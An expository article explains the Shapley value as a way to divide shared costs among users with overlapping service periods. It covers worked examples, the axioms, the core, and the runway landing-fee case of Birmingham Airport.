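# The Shapley value as a rule for sharing costs among users who arrive and leave over time

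## Shared costs, service periods and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a common cost among the people or organisations that cause it. Each user pays the extra cost they add, averaged over all possible orders of adding the users. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in "A Value for n-Person Games" (1953). Hart described it in *Shapley Value* (2008) as "a central solution concept in cooperative game theory", the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the result.

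Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, describes two typical features of sharing a common cost: the charges must add up to exactly the cost, and there is no objective basis for assigning that cost to particular users. When users come and go, each has a service period, the time when they need the facility. Overlapping service periods complicate the problem further because the same money then serves several users at once.

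### Three users of one machine

Suppose a machine costs 12 for each day it is used, however many people use it that day. Ana needs it on days 1 to 3, Ben on days 2 and 3, and Cora on days 4 to 6. The machine runs for six days, so the bill is 72.

Calculating the Shapley value requires a cost function, which gives, for every group of users, the cost of serving only that group.

| Group | Days the machine runs | Cost |
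|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 0 |
| Ana | 1–3 | 36 |
| Ben | 2–3 | 24 |
| Cora | 4–6 | 36 |
| Ana and Ben | 1–3 | 36 |
| Ana and Cora | 1–6 | 72 |
| Ben and Cora | 2–6 | 60 |
| All three | 1–6 | 72 |

Only the last line describes something that happened. The others are estimates of what would have happened with fewer users, and making those estimates is most of the work in real cases.

A user's marginal cost is the extra cost of adding that user to a given group. Ben's is 24 if nobody else has the machine and 0 if Ana already has it, because she is there on both of his days. Three users can be added in six different orders, and each user has one marginal cost in each order.

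| Order of counting | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cora adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cora | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Ana, Cora, Ben | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Ben, Ana, Cora | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Ben, Cora, Ana | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Cora, Ana, Ben | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Cora, Ben, Ana | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| **Average** | **24** | **12** | **36** |

The averages are the Shapley value: Ana pays 24, Ben 12 and Cora 36, which makes 72.

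Two simpler rules give different answers. Under equal shares, everyone pays 24. Ben would pay the same if he had the machine to himself, so he gains nothing from sharing it, while Cora pays 24 for three days that cost 36, although nobody else used the machine on those days. Under shares proportional to days used, each of the eight user-days costs 9, so Ana pays 27, Ben 18 and Cora 27. Ana and Cora pay the same for three days, which looks fairer, even though Ana's days cost less to provide because Ben shared two of them. The proportional rule spreads the saving from their overlap over all three users, so Cora receives part of a saving to which she contributed nothing.

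Proportional rules have the practical advantage of simplicity. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, thought them preferable to a more elaborate method then standard for reservoirs, provided that the measure used to divide the costs seems fair and nobody disputes the figures. But these rules can charge a group more than it would spend on its own. In their study of a joint water supply for municipalities in southern Sweden, with a total cost of 83.82 million kronor, dividing the cost by population would have charged the group around Malmö 34.22 million, although it could have supplied itself for 20.81 million.

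### The orders are hypothetical

The first row of the table lists Ana, Ben and Cora in their actual order of arrival. In that row Ben pays nothing, because Ana has already paid for days 2 and 3. A manager could charge people that way, but it would be a different rule, and it would be hard on whoever comes first. The Shapley value gives the actual order a weight of one sixth, the same as every other order.

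When Ben is counted before Ana, he still uses the machine on days 2 and 3. Ana's three days are simply added to a bill that already includes Ben's two, which raises it by 12, for day 1. Young describes the orders as an imaginary sign-up in which people commit in random order and each pays the incremental cost on joining. The sign-up need not take place, since the participants can calculate their expected charges beforehand. Shapley also used a random order of players (game theory's word for users), with all orders equally likely, when he restated his definition in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967).

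The assumption of equal likelihood can be disputed. Venkatesh, in *The Shapley Value, or How to Split a Bill*, advises caution when participants do not take part on identical terms, because the averaging treats them all as equally irreplaceable. In his example, a business owner receives half the profit and the workers divide the other half, although in a real labour market a worker may be far easier to replace than the owner.

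### The general formula

For any number of users n, the share of user i is

share of i = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(S + i) − c(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. Here s is the number of users in S, c is the cost function, and S + i is the group after i joins. The second bracket is therefore i's marginal cost. The exclamation mark denotes a factorial. For example, 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. By convention, 0! is 1.

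The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are s! ways to order the members of S, (n − s − 1)! ways to order the users who come after i, and n! orders in all. With three users, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. Ana's share is then 36/3 + 12/6 + 36/6 + 12/3 = 12 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 24, as before. A user is equally likely to come first, second or last, so each group size has the same total weight, split equally among the groups of that size.

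Without the weights, a plain average over groups can collect the wrong total. It works for Ana, Ben and Cora, but it fails in a small example from Young and colleagues, in which three towns need water. Supplying them separately costs 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million dollars. Supplying the first two together costs 10.3 million, the last two 5.3 million, and the first and third, which are too far apart to save anything, 8.0 million. Supplying all three together costs 10.6 million. Under the Shapley value they pay about 6.03, 3.53 and 1.03 million. A plain average of each town's four marginal costs gives 6.1, 3.6 and 1.1 million, which adds up to 10.8 million, more than the project costs. The weights prevent this because they make each share an average over all orders in which the towns could join, and within any single order the marginal costs add up to the full cost.

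Shapley proved that this formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms, or conditions on how a division should behave (Serrano, *Cooperative Games*, 2007). He wrote about what groups could win. Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg, in a chapter of Young's volume, credit the economist Martin Shubik with later proposing, in 1962, that firms use the value to allocate accounting costs.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of users. Twenty users can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Working with groups instead of orders reduces the task to around n × 2ⁿ steps, as Venkatesh notes, which is about 21 million for twenty users. A computer can do that easily, but someone still has to work out the cost for every group. The Swedish study began with 18 municipalities, which can form 262,143 groups. Young and colleagues merged the municipalities into six units, which reduced the number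 of groups to 63.

### Three kinds of cost

The machine's cost accrues daily, and each day's charge depends only on who is present that day. Ana's 24 is therefore final on the evening of day 3. Cora is never present on the same day as Ana, so whether Cora arrives does not affect what Ana owes.

A set-up cost is a one-off cost that is the same however many users benefit. A user's share of it can depend on people who arrive after that user has left. If installing the machine costs a further 30, the first user in any order adds 30 and the others add nothing, so each of the three pays 10. But if Ana and Ben settle up on day 3 without knowing about Cora, they will pay 15 each, and someone will owe them a refund when she arrives.

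A peak cost depends only on the highest total demand at any one time. If the supplier charged for the largest number of simultaneous users, it would charge for two here. The overlap between Ana and Ben, which saves money under the daily charge, would then raise the bill.

### The core and concavity

Charges can add up to the total cost and still give some users a reason to leave. The core is the set of cost divisions under which no group pays more than the cost of serving it alone.

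In the core, Cora pays at most 36, and Ana and Ben together pay at most 36. The total is 72, so both amounts must be exactly 36. Ana alone may pay at most 36 and Ben at most 24, so Ana's charge can be anywhere from 12 to 36, with Ben paying the rest of their joint 36. The Shapley value charges Ana the midpoint of this range. Equal shares fall outside the core because Ana and Ben together pay 48, when they could have hired a machine for days 1 to 3 for 36. Proportional shares also fall outside it, because the two together pay 45.

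The same test can also be read as a ban on subsidies. Adding Cora to the other two costs 36, so if she pays 27, Ana and Ben cover the other 9. Young shows that the two readings are equivalent whenever the charges add up to the total cost. In that case, no group pays more than its stand-alone cost if and only if every group pays at least the cost it adds to the rest. Unlike the argument from self-interest, the objection to subsidies applies even when users are not free to leave.

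A core can be empty, but Shapley proved in 1971 that a concave cost function always has a nonempty core, which contains the Shapley value. A cost function is concave if a user's marginal cost never rises as the group they join grows. The daily charge is concave because a user adds 12 for each of their days that the group doesn't already cover, and adding members to a group never reduces the days it covers. Ben, for example, adds 24 to an empty group or to Cora alone, and nothing to a group that includes Ana. The table of orders shows why the Shapley value lies in the core here. Its six rows contain only two different divisions, one with Ana paying 36 and Ben nothing, the other with Ana paying 12 and Ben 24. These are the two ends of the core, and the Shapley value lies between them because it is the average of the six rows.

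Without concavity, the Shapley value may fall outside the core. Venkatesh imagines two friends who would spend 20 and 25 dollars dining alone but spend 55 together, because each orders more freely in company. The Shapley value charges them 25 and 30 dollars, so each pays more than when dining alone. No division of the bill is in the core, because 55 dollars is more than the 45 they would spend separately, and at least one friend must therefore pay more than when dining alone.

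The Shapley value can fall outside the core even when one exists. Young takes cost data for dams that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public agency, used for navigation, flood control and power, and supposes that an overrun brings the total to 515 million dollars. Flood control then adds 117.3 million to a project for power alone but 136.2 million to one for power and navigation, so the cost function is not concave. Under the Shapley value, navigation and power together pay 380.1 million, against 378.8 million if they built without flood control. In the Swedish study, three neighbouring groups of municipalities would pay 27.69 million kronor under the Shapley value, when they could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million. These excesses are under two per cent, far smaller than Malmö's under the population rule. Young and colleagues nevertheless counted them against the Shapley value,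 since a group that can do better alone may refuse to join.

### Dividing a bill and setting a price

So far, the users and their service periods have been known. Ana, Ben and Cora have already used the machine and received the bill, and they only have to decide how to divide it. A price is different because people see it before they decide whether to use the machine.

Suppose Ana's three days are worth 30 to her and Ben's two days are worth 10 to him. Leave Cora aside, since she shares no days with them. Serving both costs 36, less than the 40 it is worth to them. If the owner posts the Shapley value as a price, Ana's price is 24 and Ben's is 12. Ben declines because 12 is more than his days are worth to him. Ana would then have to pay the full 36, so she declines too, and the machine stands idle although both could have gained from using it. They would have accepted charges of 27 and 9,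 which are also in the core, but to find those charges the owner would have to know what the days are worth to each user, which Ana and Ben both have a reason to understate.

Young points out that a cost function contains no information about willingness to pay, and adds that no bidding procedure can in general select the right users, recover exactly the cost, and be truthful, meaning that no user gains by misreporting. One can insist on a truthful rule and accept that it will sometimes serve the wrong people or collect the wrong amount, or one can tolerate some misreporting. Young's *Cost Allocation and Demand Revelation in Public Enterprises* takes the second approach. Customers bid to be served, and a regulator serves the group whose bids exceed its cost by the most.

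The Tennessee Valley figures, without the overrun, show how such bidding can settle. The total cost is 412.6 million dollars, and Young supposes that the project is worth 125 million to navigation, 150 million to flood control and 275 million to power. Honest bids are not stable, because any one bidder could offer 10 million less and still be served. Bids of about 45.2, 117.3 and 250.1 million are stable, though none is honest, because anyone who bid less would be left out. They add up to the total cost, and all three purposes go ahead, as they should. The theory does not guarantee that bidders will find such a point, but in experiments with the Swedish data they usually reached the core or came close to it within ten bids.

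## The axioms, and why each period's cost is split equally

Shapley's four axioms are conditions that Ana, Ben and Cora could agree on before they see the bill:

- Full allocation: the shares add up to the total cost.
- Symmetry: two users pay the same if they add the same cost to every group that contains neither of them.
- Dummy user: someone who adds no cost to any group pays nothing.
- Additivity: when a bill is the sum of two smaller bills, each user's share of it is the sum of their shares of the two.

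Shapley listed three axioms because he combined full allocation and the dummy user in one. Under that combined axiom, if the cost depends only on the members of some group, those members together pay exactly that group's cost.

None of the four is redundant. For each of them there is a simple rule that breaks it and keeps the other three.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cora | Total | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
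| Equal shares | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 | Dummy user |
| In proportion to stand-alone cost | 27 | 18 | 27 | 72 | Additivity |
| Extra cost in order of arrival | 36 | 0 | 36 | 72 | Symmetry |
| Extra cost if counted last | 12 | 0 | 36 | 48 | Full allocation |
| Shapley value | 24 | 12 | 36 | 72 | None |

Under equal shares, a fourth person who had signed up but never needed the machine would still pay. The proportional rule gives 27, 18 and 27 for the whole bill, but 24, 12 and 36 in total if the manager bills each day separately. Under charging by order of arrival, if Ben needed the same three days as Ana, he would still pay nothing and she would pay for all three. Charging everyone as if they came last leaves days 2 and 3 unpaid, because the cost of those days would stay the same if only Ana or only Ben gave them up.

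### Why only one rule satisfies all four

Young sets out Shapley's proof in terms of costs. The proof builds the cost function from simple pieces, each a charge or rebate that applies only when every member of a particular group takes part.

For the machine, the first pieces are the stand-alone costs of 36, 24 and 36. These add up to 60 for Ana and Ben together, but their joint cost is 36, so the next piece is a rebate of 24 that applies only when both take part. These four pieces give the correct cost for every group, so no more are needed.

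The same procedure works for any cost function. It goes through single users, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on, adding for each group the charge or rebate that makes its cost correct. A group's charge or rebate affects only groups that contain all its members, so later corrections never change the costs already corrected.

The axioms determine how each piece is divided. People outside the piece's group never affect its amount, so they are dummies and pay nothing. The group's members are symmetric, so they pay equal amounts, which by full allocation add up to the piece. By additivity, each user's share of the whole bill is the sum of their shares of the pieces. Ana pays 36 minus half the rebate, or 24, Ben pays 24 minus the other half, or 12, and Cora pays 36.

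At most one rule can therefore satisfy the axioms, and the Shapley value does. In any order of the users, their marginal costs add up to the total, and a dummy's marginal cost is zero. Averaging over every order treats symmetric users alike. When two bills are added together, each user's marginal costs add too, and so do their averages.

The pieces also make the calculation easier to follow in harder cases. In the earlier water example, the first two towns save 0.4 million dollars as a pair, as do the last two, and a further 0.8 million is saved only when all three join. Each town gets half the saving of each pair it belongs to and a third of the further saving. Supplying the second town alone would cost 4.2 million, so it pays 4.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.27, or about 3.53 million, which matches the average over orders.

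*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms only have to hold for the cost function in question, its restrictions to smaller groups, and the functions one gets by adding and subtracting these. Users who care only about their own bill therefore need not accept the axioms for every conceivable cost function. Dubey found axioms that apply only to runway costs.

### One period at a time

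The cost of a machine with a daily charge divides more naturally into days. Suppose each period has its own cost, which is incurred only if someone is present. The cost of serving a group is then the sum of the costs of the periods in which at least one member is present. By additivity, a user's share of this sum is the sum of their shares of the individual periods' costs.

Within one period, absent users add nothing to any group, so they are dummies and pay nothing. Those present are symmetric, since each adds the period's full cost to a group with nobody else present and nothing to any other group. They pay equal amounts, which by full allocation add up to the cost of the period. The result is

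share of i = Σ (cost of period) / (number of users present in it)

where the sum runs over the periods in which user i is present. For the three users it gives the same amounts as before.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Days 4–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Cora | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

Ana and Ben each pay 6 for day 2. Whichever of them comes first in a random order adds 12 to the cost, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each adds 6 on average.

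With this formula, a manager doesn't have to estimate the cost of every possible group of users. For twenty users over thirty days, the manager can calculate the shares from a sign-in sheet with thirty head counts and thirty divisions, instead of about 21 million steps.

In 1983 Fagin and Williams proposed the same rule for car pools, where the people who show up on a given day share that day's cost equally. Naor proved in 2005 that the resulting amounts are the Shapley value, and *Schedule Situations and their Cooperative Game Theoretic Representations* (Munich, 2023) extended the result to periods with different costs. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) considers businesses in one building that start using lighting or security at the same time and stop at different times. It reports that people new to such problems often suggest the equal split themselves.

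The cost of a period can depend on how many users are present. If the machine cost 12 with one user and 15 with two, Ana and Ben would each pay 7.50 on the days they share. The equal split requires only that the bill is a sum of separate costs for each period and that the users present in a period are interchangeable. If Ben's work made the machine more expensive to run, the bill would still be a sum of daily costs, but days 2 and 3 would each need their own Shapley calculation. A set-up cost fits the formula as one extra period in which everybody is present. A peak cost does not fit, because it depends on which period has the highest demand. Users who can choose between different sets of periods also need separate treatment.

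With a flat charge per period, the cost function is concave for the same reason as it is with the machine's daily charge, even if some periods cost more than others. Munich notes that the equal split is therefore in the core, by Shapley's theorem on concave costs.

There is also a direct argument. In each period that a group uses, its members together pay at most the full cost, and in all other periods they pay nothing. Their total charge is therefore at most the cost of the periods they use, which is what the group would pay on its own.

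### Marginality

Additivity, the axiom that lets us split each period's cost separately, is also the most disputed. Several later results derive the Shapley value without it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, the working paper behind his 1985 article, replaced both additivity and the dummy axiom with a condition now known as marginality, which requires that a user's share depend only on that user's own marginal costs. For example, if Ben adds the same amount to each group's cost under two cost functions, he pays the same under both.

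Together with symmetry and full allocation, this condition determines the shares. If a bill is zero for every group, symmetry and full allocation imply that everyone pays zero. A user who adds nothing to any group's cost under some other bill has the same marginal costs as under the zero bill, and so also pays zero. The dummy axiom therefore follows from the other conditions.

Ben's marginal costs are the same in the machine's full bill as in a shorter bill covering only days 2 and 3, because he is never there on the other days. In the shorter bill, Cora is a dummy and Ana and Ben split 24 equally, so Ben pays 12 in both bills. Comparing the full bill with one for days 4 to 6 shows in the same way that Cora pays 36. Ana pays the remaining 24. Young's general proof similarly removes pieces of the cost function that do not affect a given user's marginal costs.

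Under marginality, a user's charge does not change because of cost changes that have nothing to do with that user. Suppose the daily rate rises from 12 to 20 for days 4 to 6, when Ana is not there. Her charge stays at 24 under the Shapley value, but it rises from 27 to 36 if users pay in proportion to days used.

Young also showed that the Shapley value is the only symmetric rule with full allocation under which a user's share never rises when their marginal costs all fall or stay the same. Without this property, a firm's internal charges can reward waste. Under the method then standard for reservoirs, if the overrun on the Tennessee Valley dams grew by another 3 million dollars, the charge to power would fall by 169,000 dollars. The nucleolus, which maximizes the saving of the worst-off group, has the same defect. In the Swedish water study, a 4 million kronor increase in the total cost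 would lower one group's charge by 490,000 kronor. The Shapley value would divide the increase equally among the six groups, at about 670,000 kronor each.

This protection can conflict with the core. Young proved that, with five or more users, no rule can always choose charges in the core whenever the core is nonempty and also guarantee that a rise in one group's cost never lowers the charge of any of its members. The Shapley value has both properties when costs are concave, as they are for any facility with a flat charge per period.

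*ESENSC* (2026) reviews a related condition, differential marginality, which compares two users instead of one. If a change in costs leaves the difference between Ana's and Ben's marginal costs the same for every group, the difference between their charges must also stay the same. Symmetry and additivity together imply this condition, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies it along with the dummy axiom and full allocation.

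### Balanced contributions

Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980) starts from bargaining. People who cooperate can threaten to withdraw, and Myerson looked for rules that make these threats equally strong. A rule has balanced contributions if Ben's departure would change Ana's charge by the same amount as Ana's departure would change Ben's.

If Ben gave up the machine, Ana's charge would rise from 24 to 36. If Ana gave it up, Ben's would rise from 12 to 24. The increase is 12 in both cases. Cora's charge would not change if either of them left, and theirs would not change if she did. Any rule that splits each period's cost equally has this balance, because when k users share a period and one leaves, each of the others pays an extra 1/(k − 1) − 1/k of that period's cost, whoever leaves.

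This condition and full allocation determine all the charges. A single user pays the whole cost. For two users, the condition fixes the difference between their charges, and full allocation fixes the sum. The charges for two users then fix the differences between the charges for three, and so on.

Myerson acknowledged that equal gains involve comparing one person's gain with another's. With a shared bill, the comparison is in money, so a loss of 12 counts the same for Ana as for Ben even if one of them is much poorer. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) extends the condition to cases where a group's cost also depends on how everyone else organises, and again finds that only one rule satisfies both the condition and full allocation.

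### Consistency

*Potential, Value, and Consistency* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1989) defines a rule as consistent if, after some users settle their charges, applying the rule again to divide what is left leaves the other users' charges the same.

The result depends on how one defines the remaining problem. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) defines a group's remaining cost as the cost of serving the group together with the users who have settled, minus what the rule would charge the settled users if only they and the group took part.

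Suppose Ben settles first. Ana and Ben together cost 36, of which Ben would pay 12, so Ana's remaining cost is 24. Ben and Cora together cost 60, of which Ben would pay 24 because they share no days, so Cora's remaining cost is 36. Ana and Cora's remaining cost together is 72 − 12 = 60. This is the sum of their separate remaining costs, so they save nothing more by sharing, and Ana pays 24 and Cora 36, as before.

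Other rules besides the Shapley value are consistent, so Hart and Mas-Colell also assumed that any two users who share a cost split the saving equally. The Shapley value is the only consistent rule that meets this condition.

The nucleolus is also consistent, but under a different definition of the remaining problem. In Young's account of that definition, users who have settled keep the charges they actually paid, and each remaining group may cooperate with whichever settled users lower its cost most. Choosing between the two rules on grounds of consistency therefore requires an argument for one of these definitions.

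Hart and Mas-Colell derived their result from a single number for each group, which they called its potential. A user's charge is the amount by which the potential falls when that user is removed from the group, and the potential is defined so that these charges always add up to the group's total cost. When each period has a flat cost, a period with k users present adds that cost multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k to the potential. In the machine example, the potential is 12 for day 1, 36 for days 2 and 3, and 36 for days 4 to 6, for a total of 84. Without Ana it is 60, so she pays 24.

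### Is additivity fair, or only convenient?

The game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein described additivity in 1994 as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) quotes them and argues that the sum of two games has no particular meaning when the Shapley value is used to explain predictions. This objection is weaker for shared costs, because the sum of two bills is a larger bill. The paper also finds the Shapley value more intuitive in additive settings, and a charge that accrues period by period is additive.

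Young presents additivity as a matter of accounting. A firm can divide its maintenance, interest and marketing costs separately, and the totals do not depend on how its accountants sort the costs into categories. Without additivity, whoever chooses the categories can change what people pay. The table shows charges proportional to stand-alone cost when the manager bills every six days, every three days or daily.

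| Billing interval | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Three days | 21.60 | 14.40 | 36 |
| One day | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Ana would prefer three-day bills, Ben daily bills and Cora a single bill. Under an additive rule, they would have nothing to argue about.

A more serious objection is that additivity prevents a rule from considering anyone's overall position. Thomson observes that equality is a natural goal in cost sharing, but it is not always clear what should be equal. He gives several rules and a numerical example that can be read as four businesses sharing a night guard who costs 1 an hour. They all start at the same time and need the guard for 2, 3, 6 and 7 hours.

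| Rule | 2 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of each hour | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Charges as equal as the core allows | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Savings as equal as possible, with no payments to users | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

All three divisions add up to 7 and lie in the core. The three rules also split the cost of any single hour equally among the businesses present. They differ only over the whole night, so the choice between them depends entirely on additivity. Businesses that think of the guard as one joint project may reasonably want to equalise what each saves overall. But if each hour is a separate purchase, it is hard to explain why a business that left after two hours should pay more because of what others did later. Most facilities that people join and leave are closer to a series of separate purchases.

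*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) raises a more technical objection. It gives two four-player games in which ranking players by Shapley value gets the best possible score on a measure of how well a ranking orders players for inclusion in a group. When the two games are added together, the Shapley ranking gets the worst possible score. A random search found this example immediately, and the paper reports that there are many more. This matters to someone who uses the values to select players, but people who share a bill do not need a good ranking, and none of the four axioms guarantees one.

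Young's theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, full allocation and marginality. Because the Shapley value is also additive, critics who reject additivity but keep symmetry and full allocation must give up marginality. They then have to accept that Ana's charge may change when her own marginal costs have not.

### Who counts as one user

Symmetry raises a different problem, because the result depends on how many users there are. Suppose three users share a day that costs 12, so each pays 4. If two of them merge their accounts, the cost is split between two users, who each pay 6. The merged pair saves 2, and the third user pays 2 more for the same service.

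Merging accounts helps only when they overlap in a period that someone else also uses. Ana and Cora would gain nothing from it because they are never present on the same day, and Ana and Ben would gain nothing because they already pay the whole cost of the days they share. Splitting an account has the opposite effect. If two users share a day's cost of 12 and one of them opens a second account, that person pays 8 instead of 6. Users therefore don't gain from fake accounts when a known bill is divided this way, although false identities are a separate concern once users bid for service.

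It is not always obvious what should count as one user. Young describes a mathematician who flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago for a total fare of 540 dollars. Separate return trips to the three cities would cost 120, 180 and 420 dollars respectively. A trip to two cities would cost 180 dollars for New York and Boston, 480 for New York and Chicago, and 510 for Boston and Chicago. If each city's sponsor counts as one user, the Shapley value charges New York 60 dollars, Boston 105 and Chicago 375.

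But suppose the mathematician gives two lectures in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago. Young says the users could be the sponsors, the lectures or even the minutes of lecturing, depending on the context. If each lecture counts as a user, New York pays 52 dollars in total, Boston 123 and Chicago 365. The flights and fares are the same as when each sponsor counts as a user, and the axioms hold in both calculations.

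One remedy is to give up symmetry and count some accounts more heavily than others. According to *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), Weber showed that if one replaces symmetry with a monotonicity condition and keeps the other three axioms, users still pay their average marginal cost, but the orders no longer need to be equally likely. In the example of the merged pair, if the pair came first with probability two thirds, it would pay 8 and the third user 4, as before the merger. But the manager would have to know how many people use each account, and the pair has an interest in hiding this.

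### Equal presence, unequal benefit

Symmetry also means that two people present at the same times pay the same amount, no matter how much more one of them benefits, because the cost function does not include benefits.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a single day that costs 12. The day is worth 20 to Ana and 5 to Ben. As with the posted prices earlier, Ben would decline his equal share of 6. Ana would then pay the full 12, so she too would gain from an unequal split that Ben would accept.

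Young describes how to include benefits by dividing the net gain instead of the cost. Ana would gain 8 from hiring the machine alone, and Ben would gain nothing because he would not hire it alone. Together they gain 25 − 12, or 13. The Shapley value gives Ana 10.50 of this and Ben 2.50. Subtracting these gains from what the day is worth to each of them gives charges of 9.50 for Ana and 2.50 for Ben. Both would accept these charges, which add up to the cost of 12.

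But Ben could gain by understating his benefit. If he said the day was worth only 3 to him, his charge would fall from 2.50 to 1.50. For this reason, Young considers benefits less reliable than costs. An equal split needs only a record of who was present, and it works well when everyone values the service at more than their share.

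## Runway landing fees

A runway long enough for a large aircraft also serves every smaller one. In a 1965 report for the Association of Local Transport Airlines, Baker and Associates discussed a simple way to turn runway costs into landing fees. All aircraft share the cost of the stretch that the smallest needs, all but the smallest share the cost of the next stretch, and so on up to the largest, which pays for the last stretch alone. Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that this rule of thumb gives exactly the Shapley value.

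### Stretch by stretch

Suppose aircraft A, B, C and D need runways that cost 8, 11, 13 and 18. The cost of serving any group is the cost of the runway its most demanding member needs, so serving A and C together costs 13, and serving all four costs 18.

| Stretch | Cost | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed by all four | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Needed by B, C and D | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
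| Needed by C and D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needed by D only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **18** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **9** |

In general, number the n users in order of need, and let c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ be what each would cost alone. Then

share of i = c₁/n + (c₂ − c₁)/(n − 1) + … + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(n − i + 1)

The users of a stretch of runway split its cost equally, as users who share a day do, because each is equally likely to come first in a random order.

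The same figures apply to four shops that share a building's lighting, which costs 1 an hour. They open together, and A closes after 8 hours, B after 11, C after 13 and D after 18. The formula then splits each hour's cost equally among the shops still open. Each open shop pays 0.25 an hour until A closes, 0.33 until B closes and 0.50 until C closes, and D pays the full 1 for the last five hours. The needs are nested only because the shops open together. If D opened late, lighting the building for A and D could cost more than lighting it for either alone. The manager could still split each hour's cost equally, but would have to count the shops open each hour instead of ranking them by closing time.

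Ranchers along an irrigation ditch also have nested needs, because water for the farthest ranch passes all the others. Thomson notes that the rule is standard for sharing the upkeep of such ditches. *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games* (Márkus, Pintér and Radványi, 2026) extends the result to ditches with branches. The ranchers whose water flows through a section split its cost equally, and the resulting charges are again the Shapley value and lie in the core.

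### Birmingham Airport, 1968–69

Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, applied the rule to Birmingham airport in England. They described the study as the largest numerical application of game theory up to that time. It covered 13,572 movements by 11 types of aircraft in 1968–69. Each movement counts as one user, so the general formula would require the costs of 2^13,572 groups. Because the costs are nested, eleven divisions are enough. Young gives the figures in pounds.

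| Aircraft type | Movements | Annual capital cost of the runway it needs | Shapley fee per movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fokker Friendship 27 | 42 | 65,899 | 4.86 |
| Viscount 800 | 9,555 | 76,725 | 5.66 |
| Hawker Siddeley Trident | 288 | 95,200 | 10.30 |
| Britannia | 303 | 97,200 | 10.85 |
| Caravelle VI R | 151 | 97,436 | 10.92 |
| BAC 111 (500) | 1,315 | 98,142 | 11.13 |
| Vanguard 953 | 505 | 102,496 | 13.40 |
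| Comet 4B | 1,128 | 104,849 | 15.07 |
| Britannia 300 | 151 | 113,322 | 44.80 |
| Convair Coronado | 112 | 115,440 | 60.61 |
| Boeing 707 | 22 | 117,676 | 162.24 |

Up to the runway length the Comet needs, more than a thousand movements share each stretch, so the fees rise slowly. Only 285 movements use the next stretch, which costs £8,473 and adds £29.73 to each of their fees. The last stretch costs £2,236 a year, but only the 22 movements by Boeing 707s need it, so each pays £101.64 for it.

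With a uniform fee of £8.67, the Viscounts would together pay about £82,800 a year, more than the £76,725 that a runway of their own would cost. The uniform fee therefore fails the core test, and the aircraft it overcharges account for 70 per cent of the traffic. Under the Shapley value, the Viscounts pay about £54,000.

The fees in the table cover only capital cost. AirportProblems' *Birmingham Airport data* (2025), the documentation for a software package, shows that the study's data also include each type's average fee and maintenance cost per movement. Its worked example adds maintenance to the computed charges. Without this addition, the Shapley fees will look too low when compared with those the airport collected.

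The fees also depend heavily on treating each movement as a user. If the eleven aircraft types were the users, each type would pay an eleventh of the cost of the first stretch, regardless of its traffic. A Friendship movement would cost about £143, a Viscount movement £0.74 and a 707 movement £778. This tariff would be hard to defend, because the Friendship, the smallest aircraft, would pay almost two hundred times as much per movement as the Viscount, the next smallest.

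### Dubey's axioms

Shapley's axioms cover every possible cost function, and an airport manager has no reason to hold a view about most of them. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited*, began instead with runways, listed properties that a division of their cost ought to have, and proved that only the Shapley value has them all. Márkus and colleagues restate them as five conditions:

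- Nobody pays a negative amount.
- Nobody pays more than the cost of the runway they need.
- The charges add up to the total cost.
- Two users who need equally costly runways pay the same.
- If two bills rank the users in the same order of cost, each user's charge for the combined bill is the sum of their charges for the two.

The first two conditions together replace the dummy axiom, because they require a user who needs no runway to pay exactly zero.

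The last condition is additivity, limited to bills that an airport might really combine. Thomson suggests the estimated cost and a later overrun, or the costs of land, material and maintenance. Without this limit, no rule could be additive and always collect the full cost. Suppose A needs a runway costing 1 at one airport and 2 at another, while B needs one costing 2 at the first and 1 at the second. Each airport must build the runway costing 2, so the two cost 4 together. If we add up each user's needs, A and B both need a runway costing 3 and can share it, so an additive rule that collected the full 4 for the separate runways would collect too much for the combined one.

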